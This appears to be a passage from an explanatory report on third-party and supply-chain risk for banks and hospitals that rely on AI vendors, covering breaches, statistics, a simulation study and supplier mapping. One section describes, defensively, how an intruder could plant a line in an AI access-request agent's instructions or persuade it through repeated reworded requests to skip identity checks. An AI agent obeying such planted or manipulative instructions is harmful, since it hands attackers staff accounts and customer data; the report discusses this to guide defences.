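Many outsourced operators keep copies of a client's data but have no login to the client's systems. They use the data to send marketing emails, check customers' identity documents or process medical records. The labelling contractor in the bank's AI supply chain is in the same position, as was Mercor when it lost data after the LiteLLM attack.

On 16 November 2026, the extortion group n0n claimed to have data about customers of JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard. Each company then attributed the loss to outside suppliers, according to Claims Journal's *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Say Third-Party Vendors Targeted in Cyberattack* (2026). JPMorgan said the attackers had accessed marketing data that might include some customers' names and email addresses. Visa traced its incident to a service provider in the Asia-Pacific region. Mastercard said its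 incident involved a limited number of email addresses of cardholders enrolled in one benefit programme.

Reuters looked at the files attributed to JPMorgan and found more than 16,000 apparent customer email addresses, some with phone numbers and postal codes, and 124 that appeared to belong to bank employees. It could not verify that the data was genuine. In their statements, JPMorgan and Mastercard described exposed contact details, while Visa said only that no payments data such as card numbers was affected. None of the three companies mentioned AI or named a supplier, so the incidents may have started at one company or at several.

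The immediate harm is modest, because a thief can't take money from an account with only an email address. But a thief who knows which card benefits a customer has signed up for can write a much more convincing fake email. Sharing less data with a marketing company, for example by withholding postal codes, limits what a breach there can expose. Carissa Robb of the consulting firm SolomonEdwards told Reuters that companies should look harder at how much data they share with vendors and whether the vendors need it.

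A company that checks identity documents can't work with so little data. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, reports that 153 million driving licences were stolen from IDScan, which sells software for reading and checking identity documents. That is about a thousand times as many as Uber lost through Fireworks. The total would be equivalent to well over half of the roughly 240 million licensed drivers in the United States, though it could include expired licences and duplicates. Vigna attributes the danger to a small number of vendors serving an entire industry. A bank, a car dealer and a hotel may all use the same supplier to check a customer's licence, though the customer might reasonably assume that only those three companies have it.

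In health care, a data breach at the American company Episource in early 2025 affected 5.4 million people, according to its report to the US health department. Episource reviews medical records for insurers and doctors and assigns the diagnosis codes that affect what insurers receive for each patient. According to its public notice, a criminal was able to see and copy data between 27 January and 6 February. The data varied by person and could include diagnoses, test results, medicines, insurance details and, for some, Social Security numbers.

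Episource began telling customers in late April which patients the breach affected, about eleven weeks after discovering it. Many of those patients had probably never heard of the company. The notice describes an ordinary theft of records, not an attack on an AI system. A hospital or insurer that replaced such a service with an AI product would still have to send the same records to an outside company, unless it ran the product on its own machines.

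### When the provider also runs AI agents

Attackers are known to have used AI in only one of these cases, the 2026 attacks on Korean financial firms. As far as public accounts show, the others involved ordinary outsourcing, with no AI. Providers can now also run AI agents for their clients, which would give an intruder new options.

Suppose the bank's managed service provider sets up an agent to handle employees' requests for access. The agent reads each request, looks up the employee, and resets their password or adds them to a shared folder. To do this, it needs an administrator account that is active at all hours.

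An intruder at the provider could misuse that account without installing anything on the bank's machines. The intruder would only need to add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to approve any request from a certain address. As with a poisoned skill, security software might not detect the added line. In the bank's logs, the resulting password reset would look like any of the hundred the agent performs each day.

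An attacker could write to the agent directly, without breaking into the provider's systems. They could send it fifty differently worded requests overnight, whereas phoning a human help desk fifty times with slightly different stories would probably make the technicians suspicious. If the provider uses one agent for all 40 of its clients, a wording that works at one will probably work at others. The provider could reduce this risk by having ordinary software that the agent can't override check the requester's identity, for example by calling back the number in the staff directory. An agent that only has a written instruction to check identities could still be persuaded to skip the check.

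The agent would also keep records of its work, including the requests it read and perhaps the temporary passwords it issued. Cursor's attackers found working credentials in records of this kind. A managed service provider that stored these records for all its clients in one place would create another target. A bank that hired the provider years ago to install updates might not know that the records exist.

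## How often suppliers are the way in, and how far one breach spreads

The American telecoms company Verizon found that a third party played a part in 48% of the data breaches it analysed for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), up from 30% a year earlier. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, all from the year to 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers.

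Verizon's 48% covers much more than breaches in which attackers first broke into a supplier. It also includes breaches in which attackers used a supplier's connection or credentials, stole data that a supplier was storing, or got in through a supplier's product, whether through hidden malicious code or an ordinary flaw. If a hospital fails to update its firewall and an attacker exploits the old flaw, Verizon will usually count the firewall's maker as the third party, although nobody broke into the maker.

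Industry figures from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) suggest that these product flaws matter a great deal to the total.

| Industry | Confirmed breaches | Third party involved | Began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Over 22,000 | 48% | 31% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 61% | 38% |
| Education | 1,252 | 40% | 34% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 34% | 22% |
| Health care | 1,438 | 32% | 20% |

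Finance and health care have the lowest third-party shares in the table and also the fewest breaches that began with an exploited flaw. The 31% figure excludes breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, so exploited flaws began about 28% of all breaches. Since 48% of all breaches involved a third party, at least 20% involved one in some other way. For the kinds of supplier breach that hit Uber or the Korean asset managers, 20% is a better guide than 48%.

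Some of the increase since last year may come from Verizon adding contributors and gathering more cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns, which often hit many customers of one product. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between industries. In health care, 96% of the recorded incidents were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance, so the small gap between the two industries' third-party shares probably means little.

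### What banks and hospitals report

The share is lower at euro area banks, where about one in five cyber incidents began at a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The article summarises a European Central Bank (ECB) study, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026). Most of the major incidents had limited effects, and relatively few were malicious.

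*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) gives a higher figure, taken from EU regulators' first annual report on incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The regulators' report covers technology failures, including crashes and bad updates as well as attacks. If a cloud company accidentally stopped a bank's card payments for a morning, the incident could appear in these statistics but not in Verizon's, which count only confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party. The European figures are therefore a better measure of how often suppliers disrupt banks than of how often attackers use suppliers to get in.

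American health data show how much harm a single supplier can do. Hospitals, insurers and the suppliers that handle patient information for them, which the law calls business associates, must report breaches of that information to the US health department. *Business associate breaches account for the largest percentage of breached patient records* (2025), a post on the news site DataBreaches.net, describes an analysis of the 2024 reports. Business associates filed 16% of the reports but accounted for the largest share of the breached records, while hospitals, doctors and other providers filed 73% of the reports and accounted for 24% of the records.

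The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 243 million people, 192 million of them in a single breach. Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024* identifies that breach as the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments for much of the American health system. Excluding it lowers the average from about 366,000 people per breach to about 77,000.

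Change Healthcare first reported a placeholder figure of 500 affected people and did not report 192.7 million until July 2025. The DataBreaches.net post appeared in February 2025, so it probably understates the suppliers' share of records.

Totals like these depend heavily on whether a giant breach happens that year. The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* counts a record 772 large breaches in 2025, but they affected about 140 million people, far fewer than in 2024. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes more than half of the records in its count to a few events: a 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem, the Change Healthcare attack, and a group of third-party breaches in 2023 that included thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

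The 16% figure is a poor estimate of how often health breaches begin at a supplier. After a breach, the supplier must tell the hospital, and the hospital can either report it to the government or ask the supplier to do so. A breach at a supplier with 50 hospital clients could therefore appear as one report from the supplier or as 50 reports from hospitals.

None of these figures separates AI suppliers from other suppliers, so they can't yet show whether an AI vendor is more likely to suffer a breach than a payroll company. Verizon classifies third parties by their relationship to the victim, and the health department records who reported a breach, how it happened and where the data was. Even with a category for AI suppliers, some breaches would be hard to classify. A company whose keys were stolen through LiteLLM was using AI software, but the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that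 has nothing to do with AI. Verizon's data also stops in October 2025, before the attacks on LiteLLM and Fireworks.

### Forty suppliers, or one that everybody shares

A bank's risk of being harmed by a supplier breach grows with the number of suppliers, even if each one looks fairly safe on its own. Suppose a bank has 40 suppliers, and each has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of a breach that harms the bank. If the breaches are independent, the chance of a year without one is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one is about 55%.

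The bank could reduce this to 33% by halving the risk at every supplier, or to 18% by keeping only ten of them. Real suppliers are not independent, because many use the same cloud companies and software packages. If each supplier's risk stays at 2%, these links make a year with no breach more likely, but also raise the chance that several suppliers are breached together.

Suppose 100 banks each have one AI vendor, and every vendor again has a 2% yearly chance of a harmful breach. In one version each bank has a different vendor, and in the other they all share one, so a breach there harms every bank.

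| | Separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks harmed per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no bank is harmed | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more are harmed | About 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 are harmed | Practically zero | 2% |

Each bank has the same 2% risk in both versions, so a risk manager who looks only at her own bank would see no reason to avoid the popular vendor. But if two banks lose their customer assistants, they can hire temporary call-centre staff and outside investigators, whereas if a hundred banks lose theirs on the same morning, most will have to wait for that help. The danger that many firms fail together because they rely on the same supplier is called concentration risk.

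A breach at a shared vendor often harms only some of its customers. For example, only a few of Fireworks' customers have publicly described losses. The 2% chance that all 100 banks are harmed is therefore too high for a real vendor with the same chance of a breach, unless the attackers stop the service altogether or can reach every customer through one system.

### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

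*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how a breach at one AI vendor might spread through an invented banking system with 60 vendors and 220 banks, 13 of them very large. A bank uses about 11 vendors on average, and the most popular vendor serves 194 banks. The banks also have 1,400 financial exposures to one another. Each run starts with an attacker inside one vendor and lasts 25 to 30 simulated days.

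The attack spreads first between vendors. On each day, a vendor that is still safe becomes infected with probability

P = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of infected vendors with which it shares at least one bank, and α is the chance that any one of them infects it that day. Leytes sets α at 0.10, so a vendor with three infected neighbours has a 27% chance of infection. An infected vendor recovers each day with probability γ, set at 0.18, which represents patching. An infection lasts between five and six days on average, and the vendor is then immune.

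Infected vendors then cause trouble at their customers. The trouble at a bank is a number *x* between 0 and 1, called its impairment. Each infected vendor has a daily chance *h* of raising it by a random amount between 0.10 and 0.35:

h = β × (s ÷ A) × (0.5 + d)

Here *s* is the bank's exposure to that vendor, *A* is the bank's total assets, *d* is its dependence on AI, from 0 to 1, and the multiplier β is 6. If the exposure is 5% of the bank's assets and *d* is 0.5, the vendor has a 30% chance each day of making things worse. The formula makes more sense if *s* is an amount of money. The paper describes *s* as the fraction of the bank's AI work that passes through the vendor, but dividing that fraction by *A* would make the largest banks almost immune.

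In the last stage, troubled banks pass losses to other banks. A bank *i* does this once its impairment reaches a threshold τ, set at 0.40, or once it has defaulted. The shock to bank *j* is the sum over all such banks:

Δⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼ × η × x̃ᵢ

The exposure between the two banks is *w*ᵢⱼ, and η, set at 0.55, is the part of it that bank *j* can lose. The last term, *x̃*ᵢ, is 1 if bank *i* has defaulted and equals its impairment otherwise. Bank *j* defaults when

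Δⱼ > (1 − φ) × κⱼ × Aⱼ

where κⱼ is its capital as a share of its assets *A*ⱼ. The term φ, set at 0.06, lowers the limit slightly to allow for fire sales, in which banks that need cash quickly sell assets at poor prices.

For example, a bank with $200 billion in assets and a capital ratio of 13.5% has $27 billion in capital, and it defaults if the shock exceeds $25.4 billion. If it has a $30 billion exposure to a bank that defaults, the shock is $16.5 billion and it survives, but two such defaults would cause it to default too.

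Leytes ran the simulation with vendors of high, middle and low "criticality", a score that also helps determine how many banks a vendor serves.

| Where the attack starts | Most banks impaired at once | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One top-tier vendor | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One mid-tier vendor | 71 | $194 billion |
| One low-tier vendor | 12 | None |
| Two top-tier vendors | 187 | $3,021 billion |
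| Ten random low-criticality vendors | About 27 | Almost none |
| One top-tier vendor, patching takes twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion |

The average loss was 8.3 times higher for top-tier vendors than for mid-tier ones, but their criticality was only 3.1 times higher. Leytes attributes this to the top vendors' additional customers, which include more of the largest banks. A regulator who ranked vendors by criticality alone would therefore underestimate the gap between the tiers.

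Patching speed also made a large difference in Leytes's simulation, which varied patching time from a quarter of normal to three times normal. Both impairment and the worst losses rose more and more steeply as patching slowed, and doubling the time raised the average loss from a top-tier attack by 45%. Among real organisations, Verizon found that the median time to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting rose from 32 to 43 days in a year. Those organisations were mostly customers installing updates, whereas the simulation concerns how quickly a vendor repairs its own service.

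### How much the simulation can show

All of the data is synthetic, and Leytes warns against treating the results as a forecast for any real institution. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering. The company therefore knows the market well but also has a commercial interest in how banks and regulators think about vendor risk.

The results depend heavily on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that vendors can infect each other merely because they share a customer. A typical vendor in the simulation shares a bank with about 41 of the others, and by the paper's calculation one infected vendor would infect about 23 more if all of them were still vulnerable, compared with the usual estimate of 12 to 18 people for someone with measles. Real attacks have spread between suppliers along narrower routes, such as the scanner in LiteLLM's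 build and the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. Leytes acknowledges that real spread depends on shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

The second doubtful assumption is that a bank with computer trouble causes credit losses at other banks before it has failed to pay anyone. Under this assumption, if a bank's fraud checks are working badly and its impairment is 0.5, another bank with a $30 billion exposure to it takes a shock of $8.25 billion, even while the first bank pays all its debts on time. An attack could stop a bank from making payments for a few days, but that usually causes a shortage of cash, not a permanent loss of that size.

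The 8.3-fold difference comes largely from this last stage. A top-tier attack impaired only 1.8 times as many banks as a mid-tier attack but caused 5.8 times as many defaults. If computer problems destroyed less capital at other banks, the gap in losses could be much smaller. The paper also reports identical averages for two experiments that it describes as having different numbers of runs. Separate random runs would be very unlikely to produce identical averages, so the reported figures may not come from the experiments as described.

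Leytes also trained an early-warning model to identify the vendors whose breach would spread furthest. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, slightly better than the 0.80 or 0.81 of the best standard methods. But the answers it learned to predict came from a formula. For each past incident, the program first calculated

−2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patching time in days

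then converted the result into a probability and drew a random yes or no. Severity, criticality and patching time were also among the model's inputs. The score therefore mostly shows that the model can recover a simple formula from noisy examples. It provides almost no evidence that the model would spot a dangerous vendor in real life.

The simulation is still useful for organising the problem. It shows that a regulator would need to know which banks use each vendor, how quickly vendors repair their systems, and how a technical failure at one bank leads to a loss at another. It does not provide those facts, and its loss figures should not appear in a bank's risk assessment.

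### What central banks say about concentration

Central banks have worried about shared AI suppliers for several years. *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) article by Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), says that operational risk may increase if financial firms use AI widely and its suppliers are concentrated, and that those suppliers could become too big to fail. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, also published a report that year. Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* lists dependence on third parties among that report's main risks.

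The warnings have since become more urgent. In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Bailey asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once or a technology that firms share.

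In November, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as increasing operational risk. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), in the same issue, found that AI can expose firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, an outage at a model provider that both use could stop a bank from scoring loan applications and a fund manager from summarising company reports.

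The British and Cambridge surveys described earlier support the claim that dependence is concentrated, but the size of the danger is much less certain. EconoTimes reports the ECB as saying that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system. Leytes's results fit the central banks' concerns but do not independently support them, because Leytes cited regulators' earlier reports on concentration when choosing the simulation's settings.

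### Whether large suppliers are safer

Concentration may still be worth its risks if large suppliers are much harder to attack than the small ones they replace. Suppose the vendor that all 100 banks share has a yearly breach risk of 0.5%, compared with 2% at each of the separate vendors. The average number of banks harmed falls from 2 a year to 0.5, but there is now a 1 in 200 chance each year that all of them are harmed together. An individual bank would probably accept that trade-off, while a regulator responsible for the whole payment system might not.

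The ECB accepts part of this argument. It notes that large providers may have privileged access to the most advanced AI models, and the expertise to use them to protect their own systems and their clients'. Many banks also have weak defences. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. A bank with such weaknesses could well become safer by moving a system to a competent cloud provider.

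Large suppliers can also have weak security. Change Healthcare belonged to UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest companies in the world, whose chief executive told Congress in 2024 that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Verizon found that only 23% of the third-party organisations in one dataset had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. They took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and incorrect permissions. These figures cover third parties in general, so they don't show whether large suppliers do better than small ones.

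Nobody seems to have compared the yearly rates of harmful breaches at large and small suppliers that do the same work and published the results, which would settle the question. The comparison would be difficult because large suppliers attract more attacks and small ones may never notice a theft. The answer could also differ between the cloud companies, which have decades of experience, and AI vendors that grew to thousands of customers in a few years.

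A large supplier also doesn't always replace a small one. The invented bank depends on both its software vendor and the cloud company further down the chain. If the vendor has a 2% yearly risk of a harmful breach and the cloud company has a 0.5% risk, the bank's combined yearly risk is about 2.5%. The cloud company's excellent security doesn't protect the token that the vendor keeps on its own machines. The bank would benefit from the cloud company's defences only if the vendor stopped holding the token or the bank stopped using the vendor.

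## Mapping suppliers, components and data flows

A supply-chain map records which companies and components a service depends on, and what data and credentials pass between them. The invented bank, for example, can't take a token away from its vendor unless someone at the bank knows the vendor holds one. Many American health care organisations lack even a complete, up-to-date list of their vendors, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of hospitals, insurers and medical companies that advises the US government.

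### From an essential service to its suppliers

The bank starts with a service that customers can't do without, such as help with a stolen card, although it would be easier to start from a list of suppliers. Such lists often come from the accounts department, which ranks suppliers by cost. An AI tool at €300 a month would be near the bottom, even if it could read every transaction.

The bank then lists the AI systems behind the service. The chat assistant is the obvious one, but a fraud model may also decide which cards to block, and call-centre staff may use a program that summarises calls. Staff often know about tools that the purchasing department doesn't, so the bank has to ask them.

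Next, the bank asks each system's vendor which model and packages it uses and which companies help to run it, then asks the same about those companies. It needs a rule for when to stop, because the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured depend on more than 11,000 packages. One reasonable rule is to continue as long as a supplier can read the bank's data, holds a credential that gives access to it, can change what the assistant runs, or could stop the service by failing. The bank can list the packages in an attached file that a program can search.

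Finally, the bank records what passes along each link. For a credential, it writes down the name and permissions but never the secret itself.

| Link | What passes | Credential | Copies kept | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and software vendor | Questions, recent transactions | Token A, which reads transactions | Transcripts, one year | Contract, bank's own logs |
| Vendor and inference provider | Whole prompts and replies | Vendor's account key | None, by promise | Vendor's statement |
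| Inference provider and cloud company | The same text, during processing | Provider's administrator keys | Unknown | Provider's website |
| Inference provider and model publisher | Model file and its hash | None | File on provider's disks | Provider's statement |
| Vendor and data company | Shop names | Vendor's feed key | No customer data | Vendor's statement |
| Vendor and labelling contractor | Sample of transcripts | Reviewers' logins | 60 days | Unconfirmed |
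| Bank and managed service provider | Staff accounts, backups | 14 administrator accounts | Backups, 90 days | Contract, bank's own directory |

The bank can check only the first and last rows against its own systems. It relies on what suppliers tell it for the other five, so a fuller table would date each answer. It would also name the person at the bank who can cancel each credential.

### The register that EU financial firms must keep

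Banks in the EU already have to keep part of this map, because DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires each firm to maintain a register of its technology contracts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's 15 tables, which share reference numbers so that a supervisor can start from a business function and look up the companies that support it.

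One table lists every contract with a direct supplier and its yearly cost. Another describes what each contract covers, including the type of service and the function it supports. If that function is critical or important, the bank also records how heavily it relies on the service, how easily it could replace the supplier and when it last audited the service. An outside certificate, such as a SOC 2 report, doesn't count as an audit here.

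The supply-chain table ranks each company by its distance from the bank. The software vendor has rank 1, the inference provider rank 2 and the cloud company rank 3. Each subcontractor's row also identifies the company that receives its service. If the bank also buys website hosting from the cloud company, that company has rank 1 in a separate chain. It has the same identification code in both chains, so one search finds both.

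For services that support critical functions, the register also records the country from which the supplier provides the service, where it stores and processes data, how sensitive the data is and which country's law governs the contract. These entries describe the contract as a whole, so if the vendor stores data in Ireland and the United States, the bank adds a row for each country, but neither row shows which subcontractor holds the data in the United States. For subcontractors, the register gives only the country of their headquarters, which can matter legally as much as where the data is stored.

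The register leaves out much of what the bank's map contains. It has no columns for credentials, models or packages, although a firm may add its own. None of its 19 types of service is specifically for AI, and a subcontractor is listed under the same type as the service it contributes to. The inference provider would therefore be listed under the same type as the vendor's software.

The register can also leave out whole companies. A firm generally has to list a subcontractor only if the subcontractor "effectively" underpins a service that supports a critical or important function. If the bank decides that its assistant isn't critical, it can list only the vendor. In Britain, firms gave only about 7% of their AI systems the highest materiality rating. The British rating differs from DORA's test, but if EU firms judge their systems similarly, their registers will omit the subcontractors behind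 most of them.

Even for a critical service, the test is whether disruption at the subcontractor would harm the service's security or continuity. The assistant would run normally if the labelling contractor closed for a month, so the bank might leave that contractor out, even though the contractor's staff read customers' chats.

### How good the registers are

In 2024, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, tested the register with almost 1,000 firms. ESMA (2024), the markets authority, reported that 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so about 47% of all the registers failed five or more. The supervisors had asked firms only for best efforts and said the quality met their expectations.

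Compulsory reporting began in 2025. The Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted 40% of the registers submitted that year, apparently counting only firms that report to the AFM. The AFM had let firms submit spreadsheets, which it converted itself, so that the firms could concentrate on the content. The 40% isn't directly comparable with the 6.5%, because a register might be acceptable without passing every check in the trial.

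In 2026 the EBA added a review of the registers' content. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the planned checks included one for suppliers named "not applicable" and one for parent company identification codes with the word DUMMY in the middle. Presumably some firms had entered placeholders to get compulsory fields accepted.

Automatic checks like these find blank or nonsensical entries, but they would rarely find a company missing from the register. For example, a bank could pass all of them without ever having heard of its inference provider.

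Supervisors have still used the registers to identify the suppliers on which European finance most depends. They collected the registers in April and May 2025, as described in Banco de España's *Supervision of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 19 suppliers have been designated as critical. Gaps probably matter less for this purpose, because a cloud company with hundreds of bank customers will appear in many registers even if some banks omit it, but an AI vendor with a dozen bank customers could easily go unnoticed.

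### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, with their origins. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of software packages that some buyers already request. Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added support for models and datasets in 2024.

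In either format, the entry for the assistant's model can list its name, version, publisher, hash, model type, training data, test results and known limits. CycloneDX can also list the outside services that a product calls and the kind of data it sends to each. Because the files have a fixed structure, a program can search hundreds of them for one package in seconds.

Most of the AI fields are optional, so a file with nothing about training data can still be valid. A vendor also can't pass on information that the model's publisher never released. Training data is one of the subjects large developers disclose least about, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment of what they publish. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

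Smaller publishers also leave gaps in their model documentation. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face, which a vendor might naturally consult for this information. Publishers filled in the section on training most consistently, and often left out limitations and test results. Ordinary software package lists are also unreliable. Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four popular tools that generate these lists on 7,876 open-source projects, and found that the tools disagreed with each other and missed dependencies. One of the tools was Trivy, the scanner that attackers later used to reach LiteLLM.

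These studies measured the material vendors use to make an AI bill of materials, not the finished lists. To check a finished list, someone would have to compare it with the vendor's live system, which customers can rarely inspect.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe several things that even a careful component list can miss. Providers often run a compressed copy of a model under the original name, although its weights differ and its answers may too, so the list needs the hash of the file the provider runs. Some components also work only in certain combinations. A search index, for example, needs the same model that converted its documents into numbers, but no standard file records this. If a developer kept no record while training a model, nobody can reconstruct that record by repeating the training.

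Component lists are also likely to omit the tools used to build the software. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's pipeline but was not part of the finished package, so an ordinary list of the package's contents would not include it. Vendors can describe the build process in CycloneDX, but doing so is optional.

### What American hospitals should ask

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to begin by finding the AI they already have, because some of it was added to products already in use without triggering a new risk assessment. Manufacturers have added AI to medical devices through updates, and AI features have been switched on in records systems. A hospital can monitor its network for connections to known AI services, look for downloads large enough to be AI models, search its software inventory for AI packages, and check its devices against the US Food and Drug Administration's list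 of AI-enabled devices.

The council expects this to produce a "relatively complete" inventory, which seems optimistic. Network monitoring can find an AI service that the hospital's own machines contact, but it would not find the bank's inference provider, because the vendor's machines send the prompts.

Under the guide's model policy, the person requesting a new purchase declares whether the product uses AI. The vendor should then provide software and AI bills of materials that show which AI features the product has, which are switched on, and which models and outside services they depend on. The policy also accepts "equivalent documentation", so a vendor could send a PDF, which is much harder to search automatically.

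The guide also asks for contracts that oblige the vendor to:

- list every outside AI service, model and data provider it uses
- tell the hospital when any of them changes
- give notice of planned updates, for example 30 days
- let the hospital approve or reject particular subcontractors.

The guide's advice is voluntary, and small hospitals can start with a shorter set of questions. The guide doesn't report how much hidden AI its methods find in practice. One of the guide's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells software for assessing vendors, and the other works for the hospital group McLaren Health.

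### A breach notice on a Monday morning

Suppose a bank's software vendor writes to the bank at 9:00 on a Monday that an intruder has been able to read the vendor's stored credentials since Friday evening. The bank has to find out which of its systems use this vendor, which keys the vendor holds and whose records those keys give access to. The times below are invented, but the bank would have to complete each step with or without a map.

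| Step | Finished with a map | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the assistant as affected | Monday 9:10 | Monday 14:00 |
| Find Token A | Monday 9:15 | Monday 23:00 |
| Cancel Token A | Monday 9:40 | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Find the mortgage team's tool from the same vendor | Monday 9:10 | Wednesday afternoon |
| List the customers whose records were exposed | Monday 13:00 | Friday |

Without a map, the bank's purchasing staff find the assistant's contract but not the mortgage team's tool, which someone bought with a company card. Token A appears in the logs as a long number. The engineer who created it has left, and nobody wants to cancel it until they know what will stop working.

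In the theft imagined at the start, the attacker copied 200,000 customers' records over a weekend, or about 4,200 an hour. At that rate, the attacker could copy another 2,800 records in the 40 minutes the bank needs with a map, or 125,000 in the 30 hours it needs without one.

A map can't recover anything the attacker took before Monday. Uber had this problem in October, when its warning came two days after the intruder entered its storage.

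The bank would also need old versions of the map. To find out in April 2026 whether it had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM on 24 March, a firm needed the package list for each build it had made that day. Its current list would show only the versions it was using in April.

Finding every system that contains a flawed component can take a lot of work. In 2022 a US government review board reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to a flaw in Log4j, a piece of free code used in thousands of products. That total includes time spent protecting systems as well as finding them, and it doesn't show how much time a good inventory would have saved.

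Whether mapping prevents breaches is less clear. The supervisors' results, the health council's guide and Verizon's figures don't compare breach rates at firms with good and bad maps. A simple comparison could mislead, since a firm that maps its suppliers carefully probably also installs updates sooner. A map doesn't block an attacker by itself, but it may prevent a theft if it leads the bank to cancel an unused token. The argument that mapping speeds up the response is stronger, because the bank must find the affected systems after every breach notice and a map lets it do much of that work beforehand.

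### Gaps, old entries and the danger of a good map

Unapproved AI tools are among the hardest things to map. The health council's guide leaves staff's personal use of AI for productivity to separate policies. A bank employee who photographs a customer's letter and gives it to a chatbot on her own phone leaves no trace on the bank's network. A tool connected to her work account is easier to find, because administrators of Google and Microsoft accounts can list the outside programs that employees have given access. Vercel might have found its employee's connection to Context.ai on such a list before attackers used it.

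A vendor may also leave out a subcontractor without meaning to deceive anyone. The company that hosted Fireworks' development machines would have been easy to omit. Many vendors publish a list of the companies that process personal data for them, and the bank can compare that list with the vendor's answers. But a company that isn't supposed to hold personal data may be missing from both.

Entries also go out of date. If the bank has 40 suppliers and each changes one subcontractor a year, a map updated yearly will be missing about 20 of those changes on an average day, and one updated monthly will be missing fewer than two. DORA requires firms to review their registers regularly and correct errors promptly, but supervisors' copies can be much older. Irish firms submitted their registers in March 2026 with data as of 31 December 2025. That data was nine months old when Fireworks discovered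 its first break-in.

An accurate map would also help an attacker. Anyone who stole the bank's map would learn that the software vendor's token gives access to the transaction records and that nobody has confirmed what the labelling contractor keeps. The bank should therefore limit who can read the whole map, but the person on duty at 9:00 on Monday must be able to open it. The bank also needs an offline copy, because ransomware could lock the map along with the bank's other files.

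The registers that supervisors collect would be more valuable to an attacker than any single firm's, because they show which suppliers firms across the sector consider irreplaceable and how quickly each function must be running again after a failure. In March 2021, attackers broke into the EBA's email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. The EBA found no sign that they had taken any data, and it did not begin collecting registers until years later.

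## Where data is held and whose laws reach it

The bank's map might give Ireland as the location of its assistant's data. The vendor that supplied this answer may have meant only that its main database is in Dublin. The model may run in a second country, the support engineers may work in a third, and the whole company may belong to an American group. To find out who could read its customers' chats, the bank has to ask five things about each supplier:

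- Where does it store the data?
- Where do its machines process the data?
- From which countries can its staff open the data?
- Who owns the supplier?
- Who holds the encryption keys?

Ownership matters because a government can give orders to a company within its jurisdiction, even about machines abroad. Who holds the encryption keys also matters, because encrypted files are of little use to anyone who can't decrypt them.

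### How one question can reach six countries

Suppose the customer in Lisbon asks why the bank declined her card. The vendor's program in Dublin builds the prompt and sends it to the inference provider, whose Irish servers are full. The provider uses overflow routing, which passes surplus requests to any site with free capacity, so a server in Virginia generates the reply without the customer noticing.

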